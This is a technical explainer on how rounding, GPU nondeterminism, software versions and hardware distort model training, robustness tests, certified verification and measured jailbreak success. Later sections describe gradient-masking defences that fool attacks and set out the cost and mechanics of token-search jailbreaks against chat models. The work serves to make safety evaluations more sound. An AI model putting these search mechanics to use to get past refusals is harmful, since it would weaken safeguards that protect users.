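Rounding errors carry over from one training step to the next. An error in one step changes the weights, which produce slightly different gradients on the next batch, and those gradients change the weights again. When a model only answers prompts, a rounding error can change the rest of a reply, but the next request starts from the same weights.

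Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, showed how quickly a tiny numerical difference can make two training runs diverge. They trained a small image classifier twice on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten classes, with all randomness fixed. The runs differed only in one first-layer weight, which they changed by the smallest amount FP32 allows. After one pass through the training data, the two models' accuracies differed by 0.18 percentage points, after two by 2.33, and after three by 10.42. By the end of training, the gap had narrowed to about a tenth of a point, with accuracies of 90.0% and 90.12%.

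A larger experiment showed that the models with similar final scores had large differences in their answers. Summers and Dinneen varied one source of nondeterminism at a time and trained 100 models for each. One source was cuDNN, NVIDIA's library of neural-network kernels, some of which give slightly different results on each run.

| What varied between runs | Standard deviation of accuracy (points) | Pictures on which two models disagreed |
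|---|---|---|
| Initial weights | 0.23 | 10.7% |
| Order of the training data | 0.25 | 10.6% |
| Random changes to the training pictures | 0.23 | 10.7% |
| cuDNN kernels only | 0.22 | 10.5% |
| All of these | 0.26 | 10.7% |

With every seed fixed, kernel differences alone caused nearly as much variation as starting from different weights. On a test set of 10,000 pictures, two such models would disagree on about 1,050, but their numbers of correct answers would typically differ by only a few dozen. Kaya's 8-bit copies showed the same combination of large churn and a small shift in accuracy. An altered picture that fools one model may therefore fail to fool a retrained copy with the same accuracy.

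The rows of the table are similar because training is unstable. Any disturbance grows until the models are about as different as two independently trained ones, so its initial size hardly matters. Simple linear models don't have this instability. In Summers and Dinneen's tests, a linear model with a one-bit change stayed close to the unchanged model throughout training.

Other early studies also found that fixing the seeds was not enough. Morin and Willetts (2020), in *Non-Determinism in TensorFlow ResNets*, found that the standard deviation of an image classifier's accuracy was 74% as large with fixed seeds as with different ones. They concluded that GPU nondeterminism dominates the variation. Because variances add, the GPU's share of the variance was 0.74², or about 55%. In *Impact of GPU uncertainty on the training of predictive deep neural networks* (2021), 12 runs on one GPU gave identical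 average losses once the researchers fixed the initial weights and turned cuDNN off. *Impacts of floating-point non-associativity on reproducibility for HPC and deep learning applications* (2024) reports that 1,000 training runs of a small network with nondeterministic kernels all ended with different weights. Nondeterminism in training appeared to cause more variation than nondeterminism in testing. For large language models, the atomic additions in FlashAttention's backward pass are one likely source of such variation.

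None of these studies measured refusal rates or attack success, and most trained small networks from scratch. Fine-tuning a chat model for safety usually takes far fewer steps, so differences between runs have less time to grow. However, Summers and Dinneen's results suggest that shortening the nondeterministic part of training reduces this variation only gradually. When they allowed nondeterminism only after the first 50 of 500 passes through the data, the final accuracies varied nearly as much as when they allowed it from the start. If a safety paper compares one model trained with a defence and one trained without it, the measured difference may therefore include run-to-run variation as well as the effect of the defence.

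### When the sampling and training engines disagree

Reinforcement learning has a further problem because it runs the model in two different programs. An inference engine first generates replies to prompts. Each reply is then scored, for example by checking a mathematical answer, and a separate training engine adjusts the weights to make high-scoring replies more probable. Both engines hold the same model, but they divide up the sums differently and so compute slightly different probabilities for the same reply.

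The standard calculation assumes that the model being trained also wrote the replies. If the two engines disagree, that is no longer quite true. A remedy called importance weighting multiplies each reply's contribution to the update by the ratio

π(y) / μ(y),

where π(y) is the probability of reply y in the training engine and μ(y) is its probability in the inference engine. The probability of a whole reply is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so small discrepancies can multiply. If the training engine made every token 0.1% more probable, the ratio for a 1,000-token reply would be 1.001¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 2.7. Real discrepancies go in both directions and partly cancel out, but the ratio still tends to vary more for longer replies.

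In the Thinking Machines essay, Horace He reported testing whether this mismatch matters by training an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems in three ways. Without any correction, the reward collapsed partway through training, at about the same time as the two engines' probabilities diverged sharply. Training remained stable with importance weighting, and also without it when he made the two engines match bit for bit. The last run is good evidence that the mismatch caused the collapse, since removing the mismatch was enough to prevent it, although He described only one run of each kind.

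Matching two engines exactly takes a lot of engineering. In *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16*, Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025) proposed simply replacing BF16 with FP16, whose rounding steps are eight times finer. They tested this on 1,460 mathematics problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter model could already solve between 20% and 80% of the time. A sound training method should bring accuracy on such problems close to 100%. In BF16, a widely used algorithm peaked at 73% in one training framework and 84% in another, then declined. The best corrected version in BF16 reached 95%, while FP16 reached 99%. On AIME'24, which was not in the training data, the best scores were 34% in BF16 and 39% in FP16.

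Before training, the format had made little difference to the same model's average score on AIME'24, which was 29.9% in BF16, 30.9% in FP16 and 28.4% in FP32. Testing only the starting model in each format would have given no reason to expect such different results from training.

The two frameworks' results differed by 11 points, although both runs used BF16 and nominally the same algorithm. Qi and colleagues attribute the gap to how the frameworks distribute training over several GPUs, but they did not isolate this as the cause. A second laboratory could not predict either result from a paper that names only the algorithm.

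Nazemi, Rybakov and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the BF16–FP16 Convergence Speed Gap in RL Post-Training with Stochastic Rounding*, questioned whether BF16 alone causes the collapse. Using the same 1,460 problems, they found that training collapsed only when vLLM used a compiler called TorchInductor. A compiler rewrites a program to run faster, which can change where it rounds. Turning off these compiler optimisations prevented the collapse and slowed each training step by less than 2%. The result held for two small models and every vLLM release they used from 0.12 to 0.17.

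The two explanations are compatible because the compiler can create a discrepancy between the engines, and BF16's coarse rounding makes it larger. Qi and colleagues also found that training in BF16 became stable if the inference engine used FP32, though generating replies then took nearly three times as long. Their results support FP16 as a remedy but don't show that every BF16 setup will fail.

The model still learned more slowly in BF16 than in FP16 even after Nazemi and colleagues made the two engines match exactly. They attribute this to what they call weight sticking. The optimizer updates an FP32 master copy of the weights, but both engines use weights rounded to BF16, and many updates are too small to change the rounded values. A typical weight in their model was about 0.025 and had to move by about 0.00006 to reach a new BF16 value. Each update was only about 0.000001, so the rounded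 weight would change after about 60 updates in the same direction, compared with about eight in FP16. After four updates, 9.2% of the weights had changed in FP16 and only 1.2% in BF16.

Doubling the learning rate made BF16 learn about as fast as FP16, but the trained model drifted about 1.5 times as far from the original. The extra drift could matter if training on mathematics is supposed to leave refusals intact, although the experiments didn't measure refusals. Stochastic rounding of the master weights closed the gap in learning speed without the extra drift. However, FP16 overflowed frequently in preliminary tests on a model with 397 billion parameters, even with a scaling factor of 1,024.

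Gao and Gao (2026) found the same sticking in *bf16 Rounding Silently Discards Most RL Policy Updates*. They also report that the saved FP32 master copy can score 12 to 50 points below the BF16 copy made from it, which matters to anyone who shares a trained model. The master copy scores lower despite being more precise because only the rounded weights were used to generate replies and compute gradients, so the master copy itself was never tested during training.

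If a laboratory publishes such a master copy, anyone who loads it in BF16 gets the model that the laboratory trained and tested. Loading it in FP16 to reduce rounding error produces a noticeably different model, because FP16 preserves differences that BF16 had removed. The change is more than numerical noise, so switching to a more precise format can make the original result harder to reproduce.

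Gao and Gao's remedy, which also uses stochastic rounding, reduces instability but doesn't remove it. Across 25 matched pairs of runs, it scored more than one point higher than ordinary rounding in 18, about the same in 6 and lower in 1. On one type of logic puzzle, every run with ordinary rounding learned well for about 20 steps and then collapsed. Three of the four runs with the remedy avoided the collapse, but the fourth fell to a similar level near the end.

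### What a software update can change

A software update can change compiler settings and many other things while the experimenter's code stays the same. *Stochastic CHAOS* (Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) cites studies including Zhuang and others (2021) as evidence that a new framework version can change results even with fixed seeds.

Some software updates change the arithmetic. PyTorch versions 1.7 to 1.11 allowed TF32 by default for matrix multiplication, but version 1.12 did not. The same FP32 script could therefore multiply numbers with 10 mantissa bits before the update and 23 after it, making the rounding steps 8,192 times finer. An experimenter who uses FP32 to reduce variation, as Yuan and colleagues did, could lose much of the benefit if TF32 is on.

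A new library version may also contain different kernels or choose between them differently. For example, an update could change the batch sizes and text lengths at which batching stopped affecting Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty's results. Such changes are common in attention, because frameworks offer several implementations of the same formula and may select one automatically. Switching implementations can change the order of addition, as changing the batch size can.

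Other software updates change the model's input. The tokenizer converts text into the numbered tokens that the model reads, and a correction to its rules can change how it splits the same sentence. The chat template adds the markers that separate the user's message from the model's reply, often along with standard instructions. If the template and the inference engine each add a start-of-text marker, the model receives two, and an experimenter who saves only the original request would not notice the duplicate.

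Llama's chat template inserts a date into the prompt. If the software fills in the current day, the same script sends the model a different prompt tomorrow, even without a software update. Greedy replies could then differ between days even on a system with perfect run-to-run determinism. Kaya fixed the date so that runs would be comparable, but did not measure how many labels a different date would have flipped. Kaya also sent prompts to a second inference engine, llama.cpp, as token IDs instead of text, so that engine's tokenizer or template could not alter them.

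Default sampling settings can matter more than any of these. If a request doesn't specify a temperature, the inference engine may use its own default or read one from a file that comes with the model. A new version of the engine might switch from one to the other, so a test that used greedy decoding would start sampling randomly. The same applies to judges, as Larsen's use of a default temperature showed.

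The measured effects of software range from negligible to severe. When Blagojevich and Sunderland moved a model between inference engines, its choice changed in only 0.25% of cases. In Nazemi and colleagues' study, training worked or failed depending on a compiler setting. Training amplifies errors, which partly explains the difference, but a software fault can also greatly affect a finished model.

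### Anthropic's token-selection fault

In August and early September 2025, users of Anthropic's Claude models complained that replies had become worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traced the complaints to three faults in the systems that served the models. One sent some requests to the wrong servers, and another occasionally caused Thai or Chinese characters to appear in English replies. The third, which involved a compiler and mismatched precision, affected how the software selected tokens.

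Claude normally chooses each token at random from the most probable candidates. The software sorts the tokens by probability and keeps the top ones until their combined probability reaches a threshold, typically 99% or 99.9%. Anthropic runs some of its models on TPUs, Google's chips for machine learning, and divides each model among dozens of them, so the sorting requires coordination between chips.

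The model computed token probabilities in BF16, but part of the TPU works natively in FP32, and the XLA compiler converted some operations to FP32 to make them faster. A setting that allows these conversions was on by default. As a result, operations that should have identified the same token as most probable used different values, and sometimes the most probable token dropped out of consideration.

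In a simplified example, the top token has a probability of 0.4012. One operation finds this maximum in FP32. Another stores the probabilities in BF16, which rounds 0.4012 to about 0.4004, and then discards every token below the FP32 maximum. It discards the top token because 0.4004 is less than 0.4012. This error would not occur if both operations used the same format, whether FP32 or BF16.

In December 2024, Anthropic noticed that the most probable token sometimes disappeared at temperature zero, and it added a workaround. In late August 2025, its engineers rewrote the token-selection code to fix the precision mismatch and removed the workaround, which they thought was no longer necessary. But the workaround had also been hiding a separate bug in the approximate method that the software used to find the most probable tokens quickly. For certain batch sizes and model configurations, this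 method sometimes returned completely wrong results.

The bug was hard to find because its behaviour depended on which operations ran before or after it and on whether debugging tools were on. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. Anthropic confirmed that the bug affected Claude Haiku 3.5 and believes it may also have affected some requests to Sonnet 4 and Opus 3, though its engineers could not reproduce it on Sonnet 4.

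An outside experimenter could easily have mistaken this for a change in the model. The model's name and weights stayed the same, but its replies got worse after a particular date. Anthropic's public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), described the symptom as a user would describe a worse model. The company's own checks, including benchmarks and safety evaluations, had not caught the problem. One reason the company gives is that Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a wrong token might not lower a benchmark score.

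A refusal test could be more sensitive, because the first few words often determine the label. Suppose a model refuses 400 harmful requests with high confidence, and a fault removes the most probable first token in 5% of replies. If the next candidate always begins a compliant reply, 20 labels flip towards compliance and none flip back. Under the exact McNemar test, a split that lopsided has a probability of about 2 in a million if flips in either direction are equally likely. An experimenter would correctly conclude that something had changed, but could not tell from the test whether it was the model or the software. Anthropic did not report how often the actual fault occurred or whether it affected refusals.

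Ordinary rounding could not have this effect on confident refusals, because it changes a greedy choice only when two tokens are nearly tied. Label changes on prompts where the model had previously been very confident would therefore be evidence of a software fault or a new model. Comparing platforms could also have helped reveal the fault, which did not affect Claude on third-party services such as Amazon Bedrock. Two laboratories testing the same model on the same day could have got different results because they used different platforms.

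The repair also changed the outputs slightly. Anthropic switched to an exact method of finding the top tokens and moved some operations to FP32. It warned that this could change which tokens fall just inside the probability cut-off and that, in rare cases, users might benefit from adjusting their settings.

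## Can rounding make a model look more robust than it is?

Rounding can make a model look more robust than it is by interfering with the test. Many attacks find a harmful change to the input by following a gradient. If the gradient rounds to zero, the attack fails even though a harmful change exists. Rounding can also undermine a proof that no harmful change exists, because such proofs usually assume exact arithmetic. Most of the evidence comes from small classifiers, and only part of it applies to language models.

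### How a gradient-based test works

A robustness test of an image classifier starts with a picture that the model labels correctly and looks for a slightly altered copy that it mislabels. Random alterations rarely work, so the tester keeps the weights fixed and computes the gradient, which shows how changing each pixel would change the loss. The fast gradient sign method takes one small step that should increase the loss. Projected gradient descent takes many steps but stays within a set distance ε of the original picture. The tester then reports the share of pictures that the model still labels correctly. If the gradient is zero, the attack has no direction to follow, and the picture counts as robust.

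### How softmax can hide the gradient

A classifier turns its logits into probabilities with a formula called softmax. If z_i is the logit of class i, its probability is

p_i = e^(z_i) / (e^(z_1) + e^(z_2) + …).

The rate at which p_i changes with its own logit is p_i(1 − p_i). In exact arithmetic, p_i is never 0 or 1, so this rate is never zero. But a computer can round p_i to 0 or 1, which makes the computed rate zero.

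If a two-class model outputs logits of 20 and 0, the second class has a probability of about 2.1 × 10⁻⁹. FP32 can store that number, but it is less than half of FP16's smallest positive number, so FP16 rounds it to zero. An attack that tries to raise the second class's probability therefore has a small gradient in FP32 and a gradient of zero in FP16.

More generally, a class whose logit is g below the top has a probability of at most about e^(−g). This rounds to zero once g passes a limit that depends on the format:

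| Format | Smallest positive number | Gap at which the probability becomes zero |
|---|---|---|
| FP16 | 6.0 × 10⁻⁸ | about 17 |
| BF16 | 9.2 × 10⁻⁴¹ | about 93 |
| FP32 | 1.4 × 10⁻⁴⁵ | about 104 |
| FP32 or BF16 on hardware that drops the smallest numbers | 1.2 × 10⁻³⁸ | about 87 |

The limit depends mainly on a format's range, so BF16 preserves gradients that FP16 loses, even though FP16 is more precise. Loss scaling doesn't help here, because multiplying a probability that is already zero still gives zero.

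Whether an attack loses its gradient also depends on how the program computes the loss. Many programs calculate the logarithm of a probability directly from the logits, without storing the tiny probability itself. If the attack aims for a particular wrong class t, the gradient of −log p_t with respect to that class's logit is p_t − 1. This is close to −1 when the class is very unlikely, so the attack still has a usable gradient. An attack that only tries to make the correct class less likely can still lose its gradient, because the corresponding term is zero once the correct class's probability rounds to 1.

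### Defensive distillation

The best-known case of a hidden gradient is defensive distillation, a training method meant to protect models against altered inputs. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) proposed it in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*. On one network, it cut an attack's success rate from 95% to less than 0.5%. They attributed the improvement to smaller gradients, which distillation had reduced by a factor of 10³⁰.

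The method divides the logits by a temperature T before softmax, as in token sampling. The developer trains a first network at a high temperature and uses its probabilities as labels for a second network of the same size, also trained at that temperature. The second network then classifies new pictures at a temperature of 1. If T is 100 and the second network needs a gap of 5 between two classes after the division, it has to learn a gap of 500 before the division. At a temperature of 1, the gap of 500 goes into softmax undivided, far beyond the limit of 104 for FP32.

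Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, tested defensive distillation on pictures of handwritten digits. The absolute values of a picture's logits added up to 5.8 on average in an ordinary network and 482 in a distilled one. The attack from the earlier research succeeded on 0.45% of pictures against the distilled network. After Carlini and Wagner divided the logits by 100 before softmax and made two other small changes to the attack, it succeeded on 96.4% of pictures, changing 4.7% of the pixels on average. The same attack succeeded on 86% of pictures against an ordinary network. The comparison gives no sign that distillation protects a network, but it doesn't show that distillation makes one weaker, because they had tuned the attack for distilled networks.

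Rounding only partly explains why the earlier attacks failed. The published version of the original attack used the logits, not the probabilities, so rounding in the softmax could not turn its gradient into zero. It failed because it gave equal weight to changes in every logit, including those of classes with almost no chance of being predicted, and distillation made that flaw worse. However, the inventors of the defence told Carlini and Wagner that their own attacks on distilled networks had used the probabilities, and rounding does explain why that version failed. Carlini and Wagner's longer paper, *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), reports that most of the distilled network's probabilities and gradients became exactly zero in FP32.

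*On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* (Papernot and McDaniel, 2016) reported that distillation also stopped the fast gradient sign method. This attack encountered gradients of zero too, but dividing the logits by T did not make it succeed, and the longer paper does not explain why.

The longer paper also introduced a stronger attack, which succeeded against distilled networks on every picture tested, for both handwritten digits and small colour photographs. An older attack's success rate had fallen from 91% at a temperature of 1 to 24% at 5 and 0.5% at 100, which made higher temperatures seem more protective. With the stronger attack, temperature had no clear relation to how much a picture had to change (the correlation was −0.05). *Extending Defensive Distillation* (2017) acknowledged that attackers could evade the original defence and proposed a revised version. It connected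 the problem with gradient masking, a general term for defences that hide the gradient without removing the harmful inputs.

Testers now treat a failed gradient attack as weak evidence of robustness until they know why it failed. In their two papers, Carlini and Wagner recommend attacking the defended model directly with a strong method, and also trying pictures that fool an undefended model. The second test doesn't use the defended model's gradient, so it isn't affected if that gradient rounds to zero, and such pictures did fool the distilled network. A tester can also count the inputs whose gradient is exactly zero, or repeat the attack in a 64-bit format (FP64), where a probability rounds to zero only at a gap of about 745. If more attacks then succeed, the lower precision was making the model look robust.

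### Addition order near a decision boundary

Rounding can also change a classification without an attack. Shanmugavelu, Taillefumier and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness of deep learning classification to adversarial input on GPUs*, studied programs that use atomic additions, whose order can vary from run to run. They began with a classifier simple enough to analyse fully. It multiplies each of 1,000 input numbers by a fixed weight, adds up the products and assigns a class according to whether the total reaches a threshold. They used inputs whose exact total lay on the threshold, so that any rounding error could determine the class.

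The experiment used weights that left only 1,000 orders of addition to try, instead of the vastly larger number that 1,000 different products would allow. Over all these orders, the total varied by about 3 × 10⁻⁹ in either direction, compared with about 0.9 × 10⁻⁹ over 1,000 identical runs on a real GPU. As the inputs moved away from the threshold, the class stopped changing at a distance of 0.7 × 10⁻⁹ in the identical runs, but at 2.4 × 10⁻⁹ across all the orders. Repeating a test 1,000 times on one machine can therefore miss class changes that another order of addition would produce.

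The variation is surprisingly large for an experiment that used FP64. If the inputs were of ordinary size, rounding errors in such a sum should be below about 2 × 10⁻¹³, so either the inputs were very large or some step used a lower-precision format. The discrepancy affects the exact distances but not the main conclusion, since the researchers saw the same pattern in FP16 and FP32.

The second experiment used graph neural networks, which classify items in a network by combining information from each item's neighbours. A standard software library sums this information using atomic additions by default. The researchers trained 100 copies of a ten-layer model on CORA, a collection of scientific papers linked by citations, and tested them on 500 papers. They ran each model 10,000 times with atomic additions and counted a paper as misclassified if even one run got it wrong. They also ran the models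 with a fixed order of addition, searched mathematically for the most damaging order, and ran other work on the same GPU to try to disturb the order. The table gives the average number of correct answers out of 500 in three of the 21 conditions.

| Change to the input | Fixed order | Ordinary repeats | Deliberate background load | Worst order found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 405 | 405 | 403 | 402 |
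| Projected gradient descent, ε = 0.01 | 326 | 326 | 313 | 309 |
| Attack aimed at the decision boundary, ε = 0.01 | 316 | 316 | 303 | 298 |

Shanmugavelu and colleagues conclude that standard tests may overstate robustness by up to 4.6%, and they link this figure to background load in the last row. But the fall from 316 to 303 correct answers is 2.6 percentage points, or 4.1% of the correct answers, so the published averages do not quite support 4.6%. The figure also doesn't describe ordinary use, since the average over ordinary repeats matched the fixed-order average to the nearest whole number in all 21 conditions. The larger losses appeared only when the researchers created a disturbance or searched for a bad order.

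The deliberate disturbance was not fully reliable either. The researchers counted it as successful if the model misclassified the paper in at least 75% of repeats, and it no longer succeeded at a threshold of 85%. Still, other work on a shared GPU could disturb a test by accident, and the tester might not know about it.

To find out what affects the order, they had GPUs add up a million numbers and recorded when each block of threads contributed. They compared the orders using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders and around 0 for unrelated ones. On NVIDIA's GH200, pairs of runs with nothing else on the GPU had a τ between 0.31 and 0.70. When they compared these runs with runs alongside a large matrix multiplication, the range was similar, but the values clustered around two points instead of one. Dividing the GPU into partitions, as cloud providers do to share it among customers,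 also changed the order, and the order was more consistent in smaller partitions. Limiting the GPU's power had little effect.

### Proofs of robustness

A failed attack leaves open the possibility that a better one would succeed. Certified robustness is meant to settle the question with a proof. For a picture x and a distance ε, the proof shows that

if no pixel of x′ differs from x by more than ε, the model gives x′ the same label as x.

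A program called a verifier tries to construct the proof. It typically works out the range of values each part of the network could produce for any allowed picture, and splits the problem into smaller cases when the ranges are too wide to be useful. If the correct class's score stays above every other score, the label cannot change.

Robustness proofs usually assume exact arithmetic, but the network rounds its calculations. Suppose a verifier proves that the correct class always leads by at least 0.000002, and that rounding can move each score by as much as 0.000003. Rounding could then shrink the lead by as much as 0.000006, enough to reverse the order of the two classes. The program can therefore mislabel a picture that the theorem covers, even if the theorem is true for exact arithmetic. The theorem may also be false, because the verifier rounds its own calculations.

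Jia and Rinard (2020) showed in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* that these failures occur in practice. They developed an efficient search for inputs that disprove a verifier's robustness claims about an already trained network. They also constructed networks that cause another kind of verifier to give wrong results. They concluded that a reliable verifier has to account for rounding in both the network's calculations and its own.

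*Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a property that holds for real numbers but not in FP32. In real arithmetic, the SoftSign function, x / (|x| + 1), which some networks use, never decreases as x increases. In FP32, it falls from 0.9375 at x = 15 to about 0.93749994 at x = 15.00000286. Adding 1 to the second input takes it past 16, where FP32 numbers are twice as far apart as they are just below 16, and the denominator rounds up enough to lower the result.

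One possible remedy is to verify the program instead of the mathematical formula. Manino and colleagues tested eight general software verifiers, which analyse C code and can account for each rounding step, on 912 problems with known answers, ranging from single functions to small networks. On average, the tools answered 11% of the problems correctly and 3% incorrectly, and reached no verdict on the rest. Of the definite verdicts, 22% were wrong.

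The 3% figure does not show how many robustness certificates are false, because the tools were not the specialised verifiers that researchers normally use for neural networks, and 215 of the 225 wrong verdicts were false alarms, in which a tool reported a violation that didn't exist. The other 10 wrongly declared a program safe, and all of them came from one tool. Four of the eight tools made no errors. Scale is also an obstacle, since even the most successful tool solved few of the problems that involved realistic networks.

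The same study measures the gap between real and rounded arithmetic more directly. Manino and colleagues translated networks from a verification competition into C and replayed the inputs that other tools had reported as violations. For 2 of 208 problems, none of the reported inputs still caused a violation, so rounding can remove violations as well as create them.

### When hardware changes the verdict

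The competition itself, VNN-COMP, faced the same problem in 2025. Each tool either proves a property or supplies a counterexample, an input that violates it, and the organisers check counterexamples by running the network themselves. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that the same counterexample sometimes gave different outputs on different hardware, so an input could violate the property on the machine where it was found but not on the machine where it was checked.

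The organisers therefore published two rankings, one with no tolerance for numerical error and one with a tolerance of 10⁻⁶. The top four tools kept their places, but two others swapped. NNV beat nnenum 796.4 to 740.3 under the strict rule and lost 697.3 to 740.8 under the looser one. The looser rule can lower a tool's score even if that tool supplied no counterexamples, because accepting a counterexample from one tool turns another tool's proof of the same property into an error. A correct answer earns 10 points, and an error loses 150.

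A tolerance also changes the property being checked. A network may satisfy the original property but violate a slightly relaxed version, so a proof and a counterexample could both seem correct. Under a new rule described in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026), the organisers check a counterexample's input exactly and run the network on a CPU with fixed software versions. If the output violates the property only within a tolerance of 10⁻⁴, the tool that reported the counterexample still gets full points, but the organisers can't use its answer to penalise a tool that proved the opposite. Two laboratories can still correctly reach opposite verdicts on such a case because, as Ladner and colleagues acknowledge, fixing the environment makes borderline verdicts reproducible within the competition but not independent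 of the implementation.

### Variation between trained copies

Even a correct certificate applies only to one set of weights. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, trained ten copies of a small image classifier that differed only in their random seeds. They used α,β-CROWN, which won the verifier competition in 2025, to test whether each copy was provably robust on the same 100 pictures. For each dataset, the table shows the results at the distance ε where certified robustness varied most.

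| Dataset | Standard deviation of accuracy (points) | Average certified robustness | Standard deviation of certified robustness (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0.057 | 54.3% | 28.9 |
| Frost in pictures of Mars | 0.198 | 39.1% | 11.8 |

Copies with almost the same accuracy could therefore have very different certified robustness. Le and Cao also surveyed 11 papers that reported 2 to 10 point improvements in certified robustness. None of the papers gave a confidence interval, and every improvement was smaller than the largest standard deviation for either dataset.

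The comparison may be too harsh on those papers. Le and Cao trained their copies in the ordinary way, while research on certified robustness often uses special training that makes networks easier to verify, and the variation in such networks may be smaller. At most other distances, the standard deviation for the Mars pictures was only 5 to 6 points.

The verifier also had a limit of five minutes per picture, so a low score may mean that a network was hard to verify rather than easy to fool. A laboratory with a faster GPU could certify more pictures for the same model. Verification can run out of time even on specially trained networks. One set of problems in the 2026 competition came from six such networks, and α,β-CROWN had failed to settle up to 14% of the properties for a single network within 1,000 seconds.

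Choosing the best of several copies is not a dependable solution. Le and Cao split the pictures into two halves and compared each copy's scores on them. For the handwritten digits, a copy that did well on one half also did well on the other, with correlations of at least 0.97. For the Mars pictures, the correlation was as low as 0.31.

Le and Cao changed the seeds on purpose, so they didn't measure rounding. But Summers and Dinneen found that nondeterministic kernels alone made trained classifiers differ about as much as new starting weights did. Two laboratories that train with the same seed might therefore also get models with very different certified robustness, although these studies didn't test this.

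### How far the results apply to language models

The experiments with atomic additions apply least to language models. A language model's forward pass rarely uses unordered additions, so background load on the GPU should not normally change the order of additions in the way that Shanmugavelu and colleagues observed. Changing the batch size can still reorder the additions and change the output when two tokens are nearly tied. The losses measured on graph networks are not an estimate of the effect on refusal rates.

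Rounding can hide gradients in language models, but under narrower conditions than in defensive distillation. Some of the many thousands of tokens in a vocabulary can easily have logits more than 17 below the top one, so their probabilities would be zero in FP16. The gap would have to be much larger in BF16 or FP32. Attacks on chat models also commonly try to make the model produce particular words. If an attack computes its loss directly from the logits, its gradient at the output is strongest when those words are unlikely. Small values can still round to zero in FP16 as the gradient passes back through the model's many layers. None of these studies measured how often rounding hides gradients in a large language model.

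Verifiers have not yet certified a whole chat model. According to Manino and colleagues, the best specialised verifiers can handle networks with more than a million neurons, whereas current chat models have billions of weights. The 2025 competition did include a text-based safety test, using sentences that ask whether the user is talking to a robot or seek medical advice. A language model first converts each sentence into a short list of numbers, which a small classifier with one hidden layer then classifies. The proof covers only the classifier. Rounding in the language model could change the list of numbers, and if the new list fell outside the region the verifier checked, the proof would no longer apply to that sentence.

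## How does hardware change which attack method looks strongest?

Hardware affects an attack's measured success rate mainly by changing how much the attack searches before the tester stops it. Many attacks on chat models try thousands of prompts and keep the ones that come closest to working. A faster GPU can test more prompts in the same time. A GPU with more memory can test more of them at once, or hold the original model instead of a compressed copy. Rounding can also change which of two nearly tied prompts the search keeps, although the evidence for this is only indirect. Attacks differ in how much computation they need, so changing the GPU can raise one attack's success rate without changing another's.

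### Speed and time limits

Suppose an attack searches for a short string of tokens that makes a model more likely to comply with a harmful request. At each step, it tests 512 candidate strings and keeps the best one. Running a model takes about two operations, a multiplication and an addition, for each parameter and each token. If the model has 7 billion parameters, each request with its candidate string is 100 tokens long and the search lasts 500 steps, the total is

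2 × (7 × 10⁹) × 100 × 512 × 500 ≈ 3.6 × 10¹⁷ operations.

The attack's 500-step search takes 40 minutes on a GPU that performs 150 trillion operations a second and 20 minutes on one that performs 300 trillion. If both GPUs finish all 500 steps, they carry out the same search and the faster one only saves time. But if the tester stops each search after 10 minutes, the slower GPU completes about 125 steps and the faster one about 250. The attack will then probably look weaker in the laboratory with the slower GPU, even though the model, requests and code are the same.

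Some attacks have a built-in time limit. One called BEAST, for example, normally stops after a minute. Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2025) considered this rule incompatible with a fair comparison, so when they compared several attacks in *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, they let BEAST run for more operations. In the example above, a one-minute limit would allow about 12 steps on the slower GPU and 25 on the faster one.

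A faster GPU speeds up some attacks but not others, so it can change which attack is fastest. Suppose the search above needs 200 steps to succeed on a typical request, which takes 16 minutes on the slower GPU and 8 on the faster one. Another attack sends rewritten requests to a company's hosted model and takes 12 minutes in either laboratory, because it spends most of that time waiting for replies. The laboratory with the slower GPU will correctly report that the search is the slower attack, and the laboratory with the faster GPU will correctly report the opposite.

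### Converting times between GPUs

Published running times can mislead even without a time limit. Suppose one paper reports an attack that takes 10 minutes per request on an A100, and another reports one that takes 8 minutes on an H100, a newer and faster GPU. The second attack seems to need 20% less computation. But in 2026 timings of a search like the one above, an H100 was about 1.5 times as fast as an A100 with a Gemma model, 1.6 times with a Qwen model and 1.8 times with a Llama model. At those ratios, the second attack would take about 12 to 14 minutes on an A100, so it needs more computation than the first.

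These factors come from timing identical search steps on both GPUs. They differed by a fifth between models of similar size, so no single factor can convert H100 time to A100 time for every experiment. The factor may also depend on the attack. A GPU can test hundreds of candidate strings in parallel, but it has to generate a reply one token at a time, and during generation it spends much of its time reading weights from memory instead of doing arithmetic. A GPU with much faster arithmetic but only slightly faster memory would therefore speed up the candidate search more than an attack that mostly generates text.

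Running times can also cover different amounts of work. A total may leave out failed runs, development and testing, so an attack that took many tries to get working can appear to take as little time as one that worked immediately.

### Memory

To test all 512 candidates at once, a simple program stores a logit for every token in the vocabulary at every position. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens and 2 bytes per logit, this takes

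512 × 100 × 128,000 × 2 bytes ≈ 13 GB.

The model's weights take up another 14 GB at 16 bits each, so a GPU with 24 GB of memory can't hold both the weights and the logits. The experimenter can split the 512 candidates into four batches of 128, which reduces the logits to about 3.3 GB at a time. The search still chooses the best of the same 512 candidates, so apart from rounding it is the same attack, though it may take longer.

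Testing 128 candidates at each step also saves memory, but it changes the attack. If each candidate has a 1% chance of improving on the current string, a step with 512 candidates has a 99.4% chance of finding an improvement, and a step with 128 has a 72% chance. The smaller search will usually make less progress in the same number of steps, but each step takes about a quarter of the computation, so it isn't necessarily worse for the same total computation. Readers can't tell which search produced a paper's results if the paper reports only the number of steps.

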